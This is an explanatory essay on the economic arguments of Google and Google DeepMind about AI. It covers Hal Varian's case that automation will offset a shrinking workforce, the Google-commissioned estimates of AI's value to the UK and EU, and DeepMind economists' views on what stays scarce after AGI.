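# Hal Varian and the economic claims of Google and Google DeepMind about AI

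## Hal Varian's case that automation will offset a shrinking workforce, 2002 to 2020

Hal Varian is an American economist who became Google's first chief economist. He started there as a consultant in May 2002, according to the European Central Bank's biography *Hal R. Varian*, and went on to work on auction design, econometrics (the statistical analysis of economic data), finance, corporate strategy and public policy. He was already well known as a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and as the author of two major textbooks. He retired in 2025, and Fabien Curto Millet succeeded him.

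Between 2017 and 2020, Varian argued that rich countries would soon run short of workers and that automation would arrive in time to help. In his view, machines would keep output up while fewer people worked, and the shortage of workers would keep automation from pushing wages down.

Labor demand is how much work employers want to buy at each wage, and labor supply is how much work people offer at each wage. Productivity is output per hour worked. A job is a bundle of tasks, so a machine may take over some of them without eliminating the job. The labor share is the part of national income that pays for work, and the rest goes to owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and software.

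*Automation v Procreation* (Varian, 2018), a set of slides dated September 2018, opened with a note that the views were personal and not necessarily those of Varian's employer. A later version with the same title, for a California state commission (Varian, 2019), kept the note. His hosts still introduced him as Google's chief economist, and Google sells some of the technology he discussed.

### Bots versus tots

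Varian called the argument "Bots v Tots", with robots standing for the demand side of the labor market and children for the supply side. He set it out most fully in February 2018 at the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, which published the transcript as *A Conversation With Google's Hal Varian* (2018).

Varian began with the demand for labor. Robots and software do work that employers used to pay people to do, so employers want fewer hours of human labor at any given wage. On a supply-and-demand diagram, the demand curve shifts left, which by itself lowers both wages and employment. He complained that most newspaper articles about automation consider only this effect.

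The baby boom of 1946 to 1964 and the entry of women into paid work swelled the American workforce in the 20th century, but neither would add to its growth any longer. The baby boomers were retiring, and they expected to go on consuming. With fewer people offering work at any given wage, the labor supply curve also moves left, which lowers employment but raises wages. With both curves moving left, employment is certain to fall, while wages may rise or fall depending on which curve moves further.

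Varian drew these curves without numbers, but an example is easy to supply. Economists measure the response to wages by elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity of labor when the wage changes by 1%. Suppose that demand and supply both have an elasticity of 0.5. If demand falls by *d* percent at the old wage and supply by *s* percent, the wage must change by *w* percent until the two quantities match:

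−*d* − 0.5*w* = −*s* + 0.5*w*, so *w* = *s* − *d*

The wage changes by the difference between the two falls, and employment drops by their average. These are approximations that hold for modest changes.

| Case | Fall in demand | Fall in supply | Wage | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation is larger | 15% | 5% | about −10% | about −10% |
| Equal shifts | 10% | 10% | unchanged | −10% |
| Demography is larger | 5% | 15% | about +10% | about −10% |

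Employment falls by 10% in every row, so the number of lost jobs cannot show whether workers are better or worse off. With that fall, output per worker must rise by about 11% to keep total output constant.

In his slides, Varian compared published estimates of the two shifts to find out which was larger. For automation, he combined an aggressive scenario for robot adoption from Boston Consulting Group with a 2017 estimate by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo of how robots affect employment. Together they implied that the ratio of employment to population would fall by 1.76% in a decade. For demography, he took a fall of 2.7% from a 2006 publication of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. He concluded that the demographic effect was 53% larger. *Our Misplaced Fear of Job-Stealing Robots* (Snyder, 2019) reported that he repeated the figure at a Stanford forum in February 2019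 and inferred that real wages were more likely to rise than to fall.

The comparison is less precise than the figure of 53% implies. The employment ratio depends on both supply and demand, so a change in it does not measure how far either curve moved. The automation estimate covers robots and leaves out most of what software can do. The demographic estimate was twelve years old when Varian used it. The amounts are also small. With the elasticities in the example, shifts of 1.76% and 2.7% would raise wages by less than 1% over ten years.

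Varian made a weaker claim in his conference paper than in his slides. In the paper's abstract, in the American Economic Association's *AI/Robotics, Labor Markets and Demography* (2020), he concluded that demographic changes were "of similar magnitude" to the forecast effects of automation for at least the next 20 years. Shifts of equal size leave wages unchanged, but he went on predicting that the labor market would stay tight for decades. That prediction fits the larger demographic effect in his slides better than it fits his paper.

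### Can fewer workers produce enough?

Varian's argument about output relied on the identity that output per person equals output per hour, times hours per worker, times workers per person. In 2018 employment was close to full and the share of people in the workforce was declining, so only output per hour could raise living standards, and its growth was weak. Varian told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that developed countries would be in big trouble without higher productivity, "which really means automation".

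His slides estimated how much productivity growth an aging population would require. The US population over 65 would grow from 46 million to 98 million by 2060, and the number of people with Alzheimer's disease from 5 million to 14 million by 2050. If productivity kept growing at its 2015 rate of 1.3% a year, the economy would be 78% larger by 2060, while the number of older people would double. Growth of 1.6% a year would be enough to keep up. By that standard the gap was modest, and the country may already have closed it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025) reports that output per hour in private business outside farming grew 1.7% a year from 2014 to 2024.

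Varian also believed that official statistics understated productivity. Peter Orszag, a former White House budget director who chaired the 2018 discussion, asked him how much of a one-point fall in productivity growth was an illusion. Varian said 25%, joking that he had been asked so often that he needed an answer. He gave no calculation, but argued that services and software are hard to measure and that statisticians did not adjust smartphone prices for quality. His favorite example was photography. People took 80 billion photos in 2000, at about 50 cents each, and 1.6 trillion in 2015, for almost nothing. GDP excludes free photos by definition, so the example is evidence that GDP is a poor guide to welfare, but it lends little support to the 25% figure. Varian called the rest of the slowdown a mystery, and suggested that a widening gap between leading and lagging firms explained part of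 it. The year before, in the IMF Blog's *Productivity, Technology, and Demographics* (2017), he had also blamed weak investment after the recession.

### Elevator operators, gardeners and hotel maids

Varian was confident that automation would move slowly because he distinguished between jobs and tasks. He cited James Bessen, an economist at Boston University, who traced what became of the 270 or so detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. According to Varian, automation had eliminated only one of them, the elevator operator. Even in that case, receptionists and security guards now do the operators' other tasks of greeting visitors, watching for safety problems and delivering packages.

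Varian used gardeners and hotel maids as present-day examples of workers whose jobs are hard to automate. A gardener trims trees, plants flowers, cuts grass and clears litter. Varian thought that several million dollars and a few years of research could automate any one of these tasks, but that automating all of them would be extremely difficult. A hotel maid works in rooms with different layouts. Robots do best in uniform surroundings with repetitive work, which is why car plants used half of all industrial robots.

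Orszag was not persuaded. He said that robots could already find their way around a room and that military drones could enter a house and map it, and he asked why machines shouldn't be able to do all of a maid's work within a couple of decades. Varian asked what the military had paid for that ability. Orszag replied that his point was that it existed. Varian conceded that more automation would probably reach such varied settings eventually, but said it would not displace millions of people overnight.

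That reply rests on cost and timing, and no longer on the claim that the work is too varied for machines. The cost argument is weaker than it seems, because a developer pays for research once and can then copy the result into every machine. Varian's slides also showed fruit growers reducing the variety by replanting orchards in uniform rows that suit robots.

Bessen's count has limits as evidence, too. An occupation can lose most of its workers and still be listed in the census. The count also describes machines that each did a few things, so it may be a poor guide to software that can do many. The Bureau of Labor Statistics faces the same difficulty. In its *Employment Projections* (2026), it notes that technology has tended to change occupations gradually, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than in the past.

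### The workforce forecast against the data

Varian said in 2018 that demography is the only social science that allows predictions a decade or two ahead. On that basis, he claimed that the US labor force was growing at half the rate of the population, that its growth in the 2020s would be the lowest ever, and that the two rates would not match again until about 2060.

The figures in Varian's slides came from Gad Levanon of the Conference Board, a business research group. The row for 2010 lists ten-year growth of 7.7% for the labor force and 18.4% for the population. The corresponding figures are 5.5% and 10.3% in the row for 2030, and 8.1% and 8.2% in the row for 2050. The 18.4% figure does not seem to match official data, which show that the population grew by about 9% between 2004 and 2014.

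The US labor force grew faster than the population in the decade when Varian was speaking, by 0.8% a year compared with 0.6% from 2014 to 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. A separate table from the bureau shows that the labor force gained 13.7 million people from 2015 to 2025, an increase of 8.7%, up from 5.2% in the previous decade. More than 8 million of them were between 25 and 54, the group whose size Varian thought he could predict.

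Immigration explains much of the difference. Dean Baker, an economist at the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, calculates that immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of the 19.2 million jobs that the economy added from 2014 to 2024. Baker also expects much slower growth because the government is sharply limiting immigration and deporting people who already live in the country. The forecast thus depended on immigration policy, which demographers could not have predicted from birth data. Varian knew about this limitation, since Snyder's account of the Stanford forum lists immigration and catastrophes as exceptions to what demography can foresee.

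The slowdown came later than Varian said it would, and it has been steeper. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects labor-force growth of 3.2% from 2025 to 2035, well under the 5.5% in his table. The labor force shrank by 1 million over the year to November 2026, according to Rainey (2026) in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, but unemployment was 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), Baker attributes this to net immigration near zero, which means that very little job growth is enough to keep unemployment from rising.

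This is close to the tight labor market that Varian described, except that real pay fell, because hourly wages rose by 3% over the year while prices rose by 3.7%. One year of high inflation is a weak test of a forecast about decades, but the scarcity of workers has not yet raised real wages as he expected.

The growth rates of the labor force and the population may meet well before 2060. The Bureau already projects 0.3% a year for both from 2024 to 2034. They meet because population growth is falling sharply, whereas in Varian's table they met because the labor force recovered. The Congressional Budget Office's *Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that deaths will exceed births from 2030. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056 (May 2026)* (2026) projects population growth of 0.08% a year by 2056 and about 8% in total over the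 thirty years, roughly what Varian's table showed for a single decade. These numbers support his worry about too few workers better than his own did, but they don't strengthen the case that the squeeze will end around 2060.

### Ageing as a cause of automation

Varian treated the two shifts as a coincidence, but Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing helps to cause automation. Middle-aged workers do much of the manual work in factories, and when they become scarce relative to older people, production labor costs more and firms have a reason to automate it. Across countries and across local labor markets in the United States, ageing was associated with faster adoption of robots, especially in industries that rely on younger and middle-aged workers. Varian cited this research in his slides, next to a chart of countries with ageing populations that were investing in robots.

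The finding strengthens his case about output but weakens his case about wages. If a shortage of workers leads employers to automate, output is safer than if the machines arrived "just in time" by coincidence. But that automation can also hold wages down by reducing the demand for labor. In the example above, a 10% fall in the supply of labor would by itself have raised wages by about 10%. If employers respond with automation that lowers demand for labor by 10%, the whole gain is cancelled.

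Newer evidence on output is encouraging. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared birth rates in 1950 with economic growth from 1970 to 2020. Across countries, one fewer birth per 100 people went with 26.8% higher GDP per working-age adult, and total GDP was no lower. Wages also grew faster in US areas with lower birth rates. Places with fewer births produced more patents for labor-saving technology, and the researchers found little sign that better schooling or more women in work explained the pattern. They then used deaths in the Second World War to separate a smaller population from an older one. Military deaths, which removed young workers, predicted higher output per worker later on, while war deaths as a whole predicted lower output. (One of the four, David Autor, thanks a Google visiting fellows program for research support.)

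On his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith doubts that automation will, in general, offset a shrinking workforce. He points out that people also buy things, and that a firm invests in robots only if it expects customers. Varian's point that retirees keep consuming is a partial answer, but not for a country whose total population is falling.

Automation may also change who receives the extra output. In *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse*, Jimeno and Basso model an economy where resources used for automation are unavailable for other innovation. In their model, ageing lowers both the growth of GDP per person and labor's share of income. The growth prediction is hard to reconcile with the seventy years of data in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. The labor share prediction could still hold, since output per worker can rise while a larger share of it goes to the owners of machines.

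### Shortages in some jobs, losses in others

The national supply of workers can match demand even when most sectors and occupations have too many or too few. In its 2026 projections, the Bureau expects health care and social assistance to add over 2.2 million jobs by 2035, largely because an older population needs more care. Home health and personal care aides alone account for 847,300 new jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026). The Bureau expects office and administrative support to lose 752,100 jobs, partly because of AI. These figures estimate demand for workers but don't show which jobs will be hard to fill, because the Bureau assumes full employment and projects no overall shortage or surplus.

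Even so, they suggest that today's AI helps little with the work that ageing creates. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* rank occupations mainly by how much language models help, or could help, with their tasks. The Bureau stresses that exposure is not a forecast of job losses, and some of its sources reflect AI as it stood in 2023. A language model can draft a care agency's records but cannot lift a patient out of bed. Robots might be able to, and Japan has subsidized them in nursing homes for that reason. At the session where Varian presented his 2020 paper, Toshiaki Iizuka, Yong Suk Lee and Karen Eggleston reported no strong evidence that such robots changed staffing. They found some signs that carers stayed longer and earned more, but not in every version of the analysis.

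Relief could still come indirectly, if office workers who lose their jobs become carers. Varian put his trust in cheap training and what he called cognitive assistance. In early 2018, how-to videos on YouTube were getting 500 million views a day, and a phone already let a taxi driver work without knowing the streets. In his own model, though, such a tool also increases the supply of drivers, which lowers the pay of those who had learned the streets.

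If people cannot move easily between occupations, the average wage can hide large changes in each occupation's pay. Suppose an economy has two labor markets of equal size, with the elasticities used earlier. Demand for office workers falls by 20% and the supply of care workers falls by 20%, while the supply of office workers and demand for care workers stay the same. Across the economy, demand and supply each fall by an average of 10%, and the average wage barely moves. But office workers' pay drops by about 20%, and care workers' pay rises by about as much.

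Autor raised the same concern at the Stanford forum in 2019. He called it a great time to be young and educated but saw "no clear land of opportunity" for adults who had not been to college. Later evidence on young workers in AI-exposed jobs has complicated the first claim. An audience member at the Council on Foreign Relations had made the point to Varian more bluntly, predicting that one large group would work ever harder while another, growing group would have no work at all. Varian did not rule this out. He thought a tighter labor market and easier training would reverse some of the damage, but he asked his listeners to treat that as speculation.

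## Google's commissioned estimates and its new chief economist, 2023 to 2026

Fabien Curto Millet joined Google in 2011 and spent several years as Varian's deputy, leading the company's economic analysis in competition and regulatory cases around the world. A draft Wikipedia article about him dates his promotion to chief economist to 2024, the year before Varian retired. According to the World Economic Forum, he reports to Ruth Porat, president and chief investment officer of Google's parent company, Alphabet. His team advises on business decisions, follows the wider economy, and publishes on technology and economics. It studies AI's effect on jobs and also deals with regulators and policymakers, including officials who might regulate Google.

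Varian had argued that automation would make up for a shortage of workers. Since 2023, Google's economic case has relied more on how much output AI could add, and the company has paid consultancies to estimate it. Most of the results are potential estimates rather than forecasts, meaning they show what AI could add if stated conditions, such as wide adoption, are met.

### Three reports that Google paid for

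The best-known figure comes from *Google's Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report Google commissioned from the London consultancy Public First. Public First estimated that generative AI could create over £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030, which it equated with growth of 2.6% a year. Six years at that pace would add about 17% to an economy of roughly £2.5 trillion, so the figure seems to mean extra output in 2030 alone, not a total over several years.

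Public First started from O*NET, a US government database that describes 17,000 work tasks in about 800 occupations. It used a language model to judge how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It weighted the tasks by their importance to each occupation, combined them using US employment and wages, and matched the American occupations to British ones. It assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years. The estimate leaves out the effect on some jobs and businesses, according to HRreview's *AI to boost UK economy by £400bn says Google report*.

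Google said in its announcement, *Unlocking the AI-powered opportunity in the UK* (2023), that AI could create this £400 billion in value "under the right conditions". The British government then used the figure in its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. In October 2026 Ben Spencer, a Conservative member of parliament, asked what evidence supported it. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, replied that it came from the report Google had commissioned (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave a newer government estimate of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central figure of £120 billion, and called it "hugely uncertain". Stan points out in *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report* (2026) that Narayan did not withdraw the earlier figure.

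The two figures differ partly because of timing. The UK government's *AI Skills Boost* starts with three OECD estimates of extra productivity growth. The middle estimate is 0.97 percentage points a year, which would raise productivity by about 10% by 2034. Officials then scale the gain down according to how far adoption has progressed in each year. They also expect a large effect, but only part of it by 2030.

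Google commissioned a study of the European Union from Implement Consulting Group, a Danish firm. *The economic opportunity of AI in the EU* (2024) estimated that generative AI could add €1.2 trillion to €1.4 trillion, or 8%, to GDP in ten years. It used an approach that Goldman Sachs had developed. Most of the gain would come from the 61% of workers whom AI would make more productive. AI would take over much of the work of another 7%, who would add €300 billion to €350 billion by working in new jobs. The study subtracted up to €100 billion because some of these people would be less productive after changing jobs.

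The 8% gain depends on widespread adoption and successful moves between jobs. If adoption comes five years late, the gain after ten years falls to 2%. If most displaced workers and freed-up time are not put to other work, it falls to 5%. More powerful AI could raise the gain to 10%. The economists also assumed that total employment would not change, so the study is not evidence that AI will leave the number of jobs unchanged.

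Implement called the 8% an "annual contribution", which is easy to misread. Jackson (2024), in *Generative AI Could Add Up to €1.4 Trillion to the EU’s GDP*, described it as 8% of growth a year. It means that GDP would be 8% higher after ten years, which works out at less than 0.8% a year. Implement also estimated 8% for Italy, in *The economic opportunity of AI in Italy* (Implement Consulting Group, 2024), and for Ireland, according to *Generative AI could boost Irish GDP by €45bn, Google-commissioned report claims* (The Irish Times, 2024). Because Ireland and Italy have very different economies, the identical results suggest that the model mostly uses the same assumptions for different countries.

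Public First's *Google’s Economic Impact in the UK* (2026) has a headline of another kind. It credits Google's products with helping to support £140 billion of British economic activity in 2025, up from £118 billion in 2023. This describes the present, so it does not depend on future adoption. For advertising, the 2023 edition multiplied what businesses spent on Google ads by eight, a ratio that goes back to Varian. In 2009 he estimated that businesses make $2 for every $1 they spend on search ads. Other researchers had found that businesses get five clicks on ordinary search results for every click on an ad, and Google values such a click at 70% of an ad click. For spending of *s*, the net return is:

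2*s* + (0.7 × 5 × 2*s*) − *s* = 8*s*

Most of the eight dollars comes from clicks that the businesses did not pay for. The calculation also does not account for what the businesses would have earned through other channels if Google did not exist, so it cannot show how much Google adds to the economy.

The 2026 edition includes a poll in which the most advanced AI users were 84% more likely than other workers to report a promotion in the past year. Public First controlled for age, education, gender, ethnicity, sector and business size, and notes that such results are associations, not causal effects. For example, ambitious people may be more likely both to learn to use AI and to win promotions.

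### Exposure, savings and adoption

Economists often estimate AI's effect on output by multiplying three numbers, which BCG's *AI Productivity Model Methodology* sets out for Britain. They are the share of work exposed to AI, the saving on that work, and the extent of adoption. Suppose that AI can help with 40% of work, cuts the labor it needs by 25%, and that employers use it for half of the work where it could help:

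0.40 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.05

The economy saves 5% of its labor. If people use the time as productively as before, output rises by about 5%.

Daron Acemoglu, whose research on robots Varian had used, applied this kind of calculation in his 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. Curto Millet cites the result, a gain of 1.1% in US GDP over ten years, in an article for the World Economic Forum. In round numbers, Acemoglu put the share of work exposed to AI at 20%. He expected that within ten years employers could profitably hand 23% of that work to AI, saving 27% of its labor cost. Multiplying the three percentages gives a saving of about 1.2%. Labor is a little over half of all costs, so total productivity rises by about 0.7%, and extra investment brings the gain in GDP to about 1.1%.

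Implement's published figures suggest that AI could perform 20% to 25% of the activities in the 68% of jobs it affects, or about 15% of all work. Implement expects adoption to reach 50% in the mid-2030s. By this rough calculation, the figure of about 8% requires AI to save nearly all the labor on the work it takes over.

| Estimate | Exposed work | Adoption in ten years | Saving on that work | Labor saved |
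|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round numbers | 40% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 1.2% |
| Implement (reconstructed) | 15% | 50% | 100% | 7.5% |

Implement's own model is more detailed, but the table shows roughly where the gap comes from. Faster adoption roughly doubles the result, and the larger saving nearly quadruples it. Exposure does not explain the gap, because Implement's exposed share is lower.

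Acemoglu's inputs now look low. His estimate of the saving comes from two experiments with early language models, and his 23% figure comes from a study of computer vision, a different technology. A saving of 100% is probably too high, since someone usually has to check the work and fit it into the rest of the job. Using Acemoglu's exposure figure and 50% for each of the other two inputs gives 5%.

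### A few hours of training

Adoption is the input that training can most easily change, and Google has tested this in Britain. Its AI Works pilot gave two and a half to five hours of training to school staff, members of the Community trade union, and people in small businesses. Public First's *A people-first skills pilot, exploring AI adoption in the workplace* (2025) reports the results of surveys taken before the training, immediately afterwards and three months later, when about 100 people in each group answered.

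The share of participants using AI at least a few times a week rose from 37% before the training to 71% three months after it. Among women over 55, weekly use rose from 17% to 56%, although that sample was small. Participants estimated that AI was saving them 122 hours a year; Public First had modeled 100 hours in 2023.

Public First describes no control group and says that the work was "not a formal academic study". It did poll workers across the country, and found that use of generative AI at work rose from 28% to 34% over about the same period, so the general trend explains little of the increase. Selection may explain more, because people who accept training and answer a survey three months later are probably more enthusiastic than average. The pilot is reasonable evidence that short training gets people to use AI, but much weaker evidence that it saves them 122 hours, because participants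 estimated the savings themselves and nobody measured their output.

### The sponsor's interest

Google sells AI and gains if governments encourage its use. A sponsor can influence a study without changing any numbers, by choosing its question and headline scenario. The British study focused more on what AI could add than on what some workers and businesses could lose. The 2023 report also included Google's proposals for a publicly accessible research cloud and for regulators to assess how they affect innovation. Implement called for copyright rules that "support innovation and creativity", and the AI Works report recommended guaranteed AI training for every public-sector worker.

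Public First also wrote in 2023 that Google had supplied no extra data and did not endorse the estimates. Yet the head of Google's British business promoted the £400 billion estimate in the report's foreword, and Google later quoted it in a policy agenda for the UK.

The consultancies published enough for readers to test the results. Implement printed its 2% scenario next to its 8% one, and Public First disclosed its assumption of 10 to 20 years. The 8% is not unusually high, since the OECD growth rate behind the British government's middle scenario implies a larger gain over ten years, and Google did not commission that calculation. The £400 billion figure is harder to defend because it is more than three times the government's central estimate for the same year.

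### Jobs lost, gained and changed

Curto Millet gave his own views in a talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* reported in October 2026. He expects AI to eliminate some jobs and create others, but to change far more, "and probably faster than we realize". He thinks companies that redesign how they work will see larger productivity gains than those that add AI to existing routines, and the largest gains overall.

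Google's AI & Economy ATLAS, a study of how people use its products, covered 15 million anonymized conversations in more than 150 countries (Nordqvist, *What Google's new AI study tells us*, 2026). People used AI in 88% of occupations, mostly for assistance (TechNews, *Google 最新研究*, 2026). Less than 10% of workplace use was automation (ケータイ Watch, *グーグルがGeminiの1500万件データを分析、職場での自動化は10パーセント未満と判明*, 2026). The conversations show what workers asked for, but they cannot show whether employers then hired fewer people.

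Curto Millet cited the personal computer as a precedent. He said it had eliminated 3.5 million jobs in the United States, in areas such as typewriter manufacturing and clerical work, and created 19 million in areas such as computer manufacturing and analytics. He credited the numbers to James Manyika, now a colleague at Google, who had worked on them at the McKinsey Global Institute, a consultancy's research arm. The institute published them in 2017 in *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*.

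That count leaves out what would have happened without the computer. Some of the people in the new analytical jobs would have done similar work with other tools, and many others would have found different jobs. The American workforce was also growing quickly for much of that time, as Varian had pointed out, so employment would have risen anyway. The totals also don't show whether a typist who lost her job became an analyst, how long she was out of work, or what she earned afterwards. The precedent is good evidence that a technology can destroy millions of jobs without causing lasting mass unemployment, but it doesn't establish that AI will create five jobs for every one it eliminates.

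### What had changed by 2026

AI has spread quickly by some measures and slowly by others. Fortune reported in December 2026, citing Census Bureau surveys, that a quarter of American businesses use AI. In Britain, Public First found that 73% of workers use AI at work at least monthly, up from 34% a year earlier, although the earlier question was only about generative AI. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of their firms use AI. The Census figure is probably lower because it gives more weight to very small businesses.

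AI use has spread faster than its effects. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7%. If they are right about productivity, the gain at firms will exceed Acemoglu's ten-year estimate in three years. Their employment forecast fits less well with Curto Millet's views, though a fall of 0.7% is far from mass job loss.

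The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson also sees "no sign of economy-wide job destruction", according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). He expects unemployment in 2030 to be within its historical range, and notes that US productivity growth is above 2%, its best sustained stretch since the late 1990s. But he calls the effects on entry-level jobs "real, persistent and widening". The first version of his team's study, in 2025, used payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work.

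These findings are compatible with the claim that most jobs will change rather than vanish, but they show that the claim can be true even as beginners lose opportunities. Suppose a software company keeps its senior programmers, gives them AI, and stops hiring graduates. All of its existing jobs have changed and none has vanished, but graduates can no longer start their careers there. Brynjolfsson warns that companies which stop hiring beginners will later lack experienced people.

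Software also offers a test of Curto Millet's view that companies must redesign their work. In a study that MIT's business school described in September 2026, the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, while testing, review and everything else take as long as before. The total time falls to 77% of what it was:

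0.64 + 0.36 ÷ 2.8 ≈ 0.77

The company can then make about 30% more releases. To gain more, it has to speed up or remove the other steps, which supports Curto Millet's advice. The result is also a reason for caution about the commissioned estimates, because a large saving on one task can add much less to final output.

The study gives less support to another of Curto Millet's ideas. In his article for the World Economic Forum, he argues that the world is full of "latent markets", where people want a product that nobody supplies, or where a supply exists without demand, and that AI can uncover many of them. Software should be a good example, since cheaper programming lets developers serve needs that were once too small to be worth the cost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that the amount of software increased, but downloads did not rise to match. New products may need time to find users, and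 downloads don't count the programs that people write for themselves.

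## DeepMind's economists on scarcity and economic policy, 2025 to 2026

Curto Millet's team studies an economy in which people work with AI, while Google's AI research laboratory, DeepMind, has hired economists to study what would happen if machines could do most of the work themselves. These economists start by assuming artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most cognitive work.

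In autumn 2025 Google DeepMind advertised in London for a Senior AI Economist to start a new line of research. It wanted someone with a PhD in economics or equivalent experience who would question existing assumptions about "scarcity, wealth, and distribution". The duties included building agent-based models, in which many simulated people and firms follow set rules and the researcher observes the economy that results.

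By January 2026 DeepMind was looking for a Chief AGI Economist with much the same duties, according to Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026). Shane Legg, DeepMind's co-founder and chief AGI scientist, advertised the job on X and wrote that AGI was "on the horizon", as AI CERTs' *DeepMind AGI Economist Role Signals Post-Scarcity Planning* reports. Google DeepMind reused the text of the job ad for a Director of AGI Economics, adding only the task of building and managing a team. The lab seems to have kept raising the rank of a single job. Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago, became director in May 2026. He has since written *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) with Andrew Koh and Legg, which presents a model of the transition to AGI.

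Much of this work appears through the DeepMind Institute, an essay platform the lab launched in September 2026. Its directors are Legg, who is also managing editor; Demis Hassabis, another DeepMind co-founder; and James Manyika, whose figures on the personal computer Curto Millet had cited. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that their launch essay is where they define AGI more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The institute describes its essays as conversation starters whose writers speak for themselves, not for Google.

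Imas and his colleagues therefore write in their own names, unlike the consultancies that Google paid for a particular report. They are still employees, and all three job listings said or implied that the research would inform the lab's strategy. The disclaimer establishes who is responsible for an argument, but not whether an employer's interests influence which questions its economists choose.

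### Paying for a human

Imas begins by asking what will stay scarce in an automated economy, because whatever does will keep its price. He gave his answer in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, alongside Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI. Imas expects people to remain scarce, and with them what he calls the relational sector, which consists of goods and services that buyers value more because a human helped produce them.

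Automation could expand this sector by making other things cheaper. If households spend less on food, furniture and software, they have more left for care, teaching or live performance. Similarly, after the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much of the work that people did in 1820, and buyers spent the savings on services that employed other people. Wages still make up roughly 60% of national income.

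Imas thinks a doctor is a better example of a relational job than the usual ballerinas and baristas, which he considers misleading. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls pharmaceutical companies and also talks to patients. Suppose AI does everything except deliver the diagnosis and offer support. If patients will pay extra for a person to do those two things, the job still belongs to the relational sector.

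The relational sector can protect the labor share without protecting the pay of everyone in it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a doctor's visit costs $200, of which $120 pays for human work. AI then lowers the price of a fully automated visit to $20, and patients will pay up to $60 more to see a doctor. The human visit now costs at most $80, and labor's share of the price has risen from 60% to as much as 75%. But the people who provide it earn at most $60 per visit, half as much as before. They keep their incomes only if they see more patients or split the money among fewer colleagues.

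The national labor share depends on how much people spend in this sector. If automated goods need no labor and workers receive 80% of spending on relational services, those services would have to make up 75% of all spending to keep the labor share at 60%.

Patel objected that only humans want a human barista, so investment in machines that build factories for other machines would create no demand for relational services. If a quarter of output went into such investment, households would have to consume nothing but relational services to keep the labor share at 60%. Imas did not answer this directly, but replied that economists should set out the possible outcomes and ask what would produce each one.

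### One print or five hundred

Imas's evidence that people value human involvement for its own sake includes an experiment with an art print. Participants stated what they would pay, under rules that made an honest answer their best choice, and they paid real money. The researchers told some participants that a person had made the print and others that an AI had, and they varied whether there was one copy or 500. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody compared a human-made print with an AI-made one.

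Participants offered much more for the human print when there was only one copy than when there were 500. The number of copies made no difference to their offers for the AI print. Imas concludes that buyers of the single human print were paying for a connection with the artist, which mass production weakens, and that they already saw the AI print as a commodity.

The AI groups make the experiment informative because, if buyers had simply wanted something rare, the single AI print should have gained value too. Another possible explanation is that buyers doubt an AI image is ever truly unique, since someone could generate a similar one in seconds. In that case, the experiment did not make the AI print seem rare to them.

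The result also limits Imas's theory. Buyers paid much less for human work when it came in 500 copies, so the premium may be small for recorded music, printed books and other things that one person makes for thousands. It should be larger where a person deals with each customer, as nurses and tutors do. Art is also a favorable test of the theory, because people are more likely to care who made a picture than who processed their insurance claim.

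Imas accepts that his theory could fail. He points out that a horse was only a means of producing transport, and customers lost nothing when an engine replaced it. The theory holds only if replacing a person makes the product less valuable to the buyer in enough jobs.

### New things to buy

Trammell objects that automation also creates new products. He imagines an economist in Mongolia centuries ago, who might have reasoned that people can use only so many horses, yurts and bowls of yogurt, and that as they grew richer they would end up spending nearly everything on singers. Instead, people found many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Trammell expects the same pattern under automation, though he says it might not hold.

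The disagreement is about how spending responds when prices fall. Suppose the price of automated goods falls by 90%. If people buy five times as much, they spend half as much as before and can spend the other half on human services. If machines also create enough new products to quadruple that higher level of purchases, people buy twenty times as much as they did originally and spend twice as much. That leaves less money for human services, even if people have had enough of every older product.

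Computing offers evidence for both sides. The number of transistors in the world has grown enormously while the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, a finding Patel attributes to the economist Chad Jones. That fits Imas's account of abundance followed by falling spending. But Patel adds that an H100, a chip used for AI, costs more to rent now than it did three years ago, even though better chips and far more computing power are now available. AI has given people a new use for computing, as Trammell's argument would predict.

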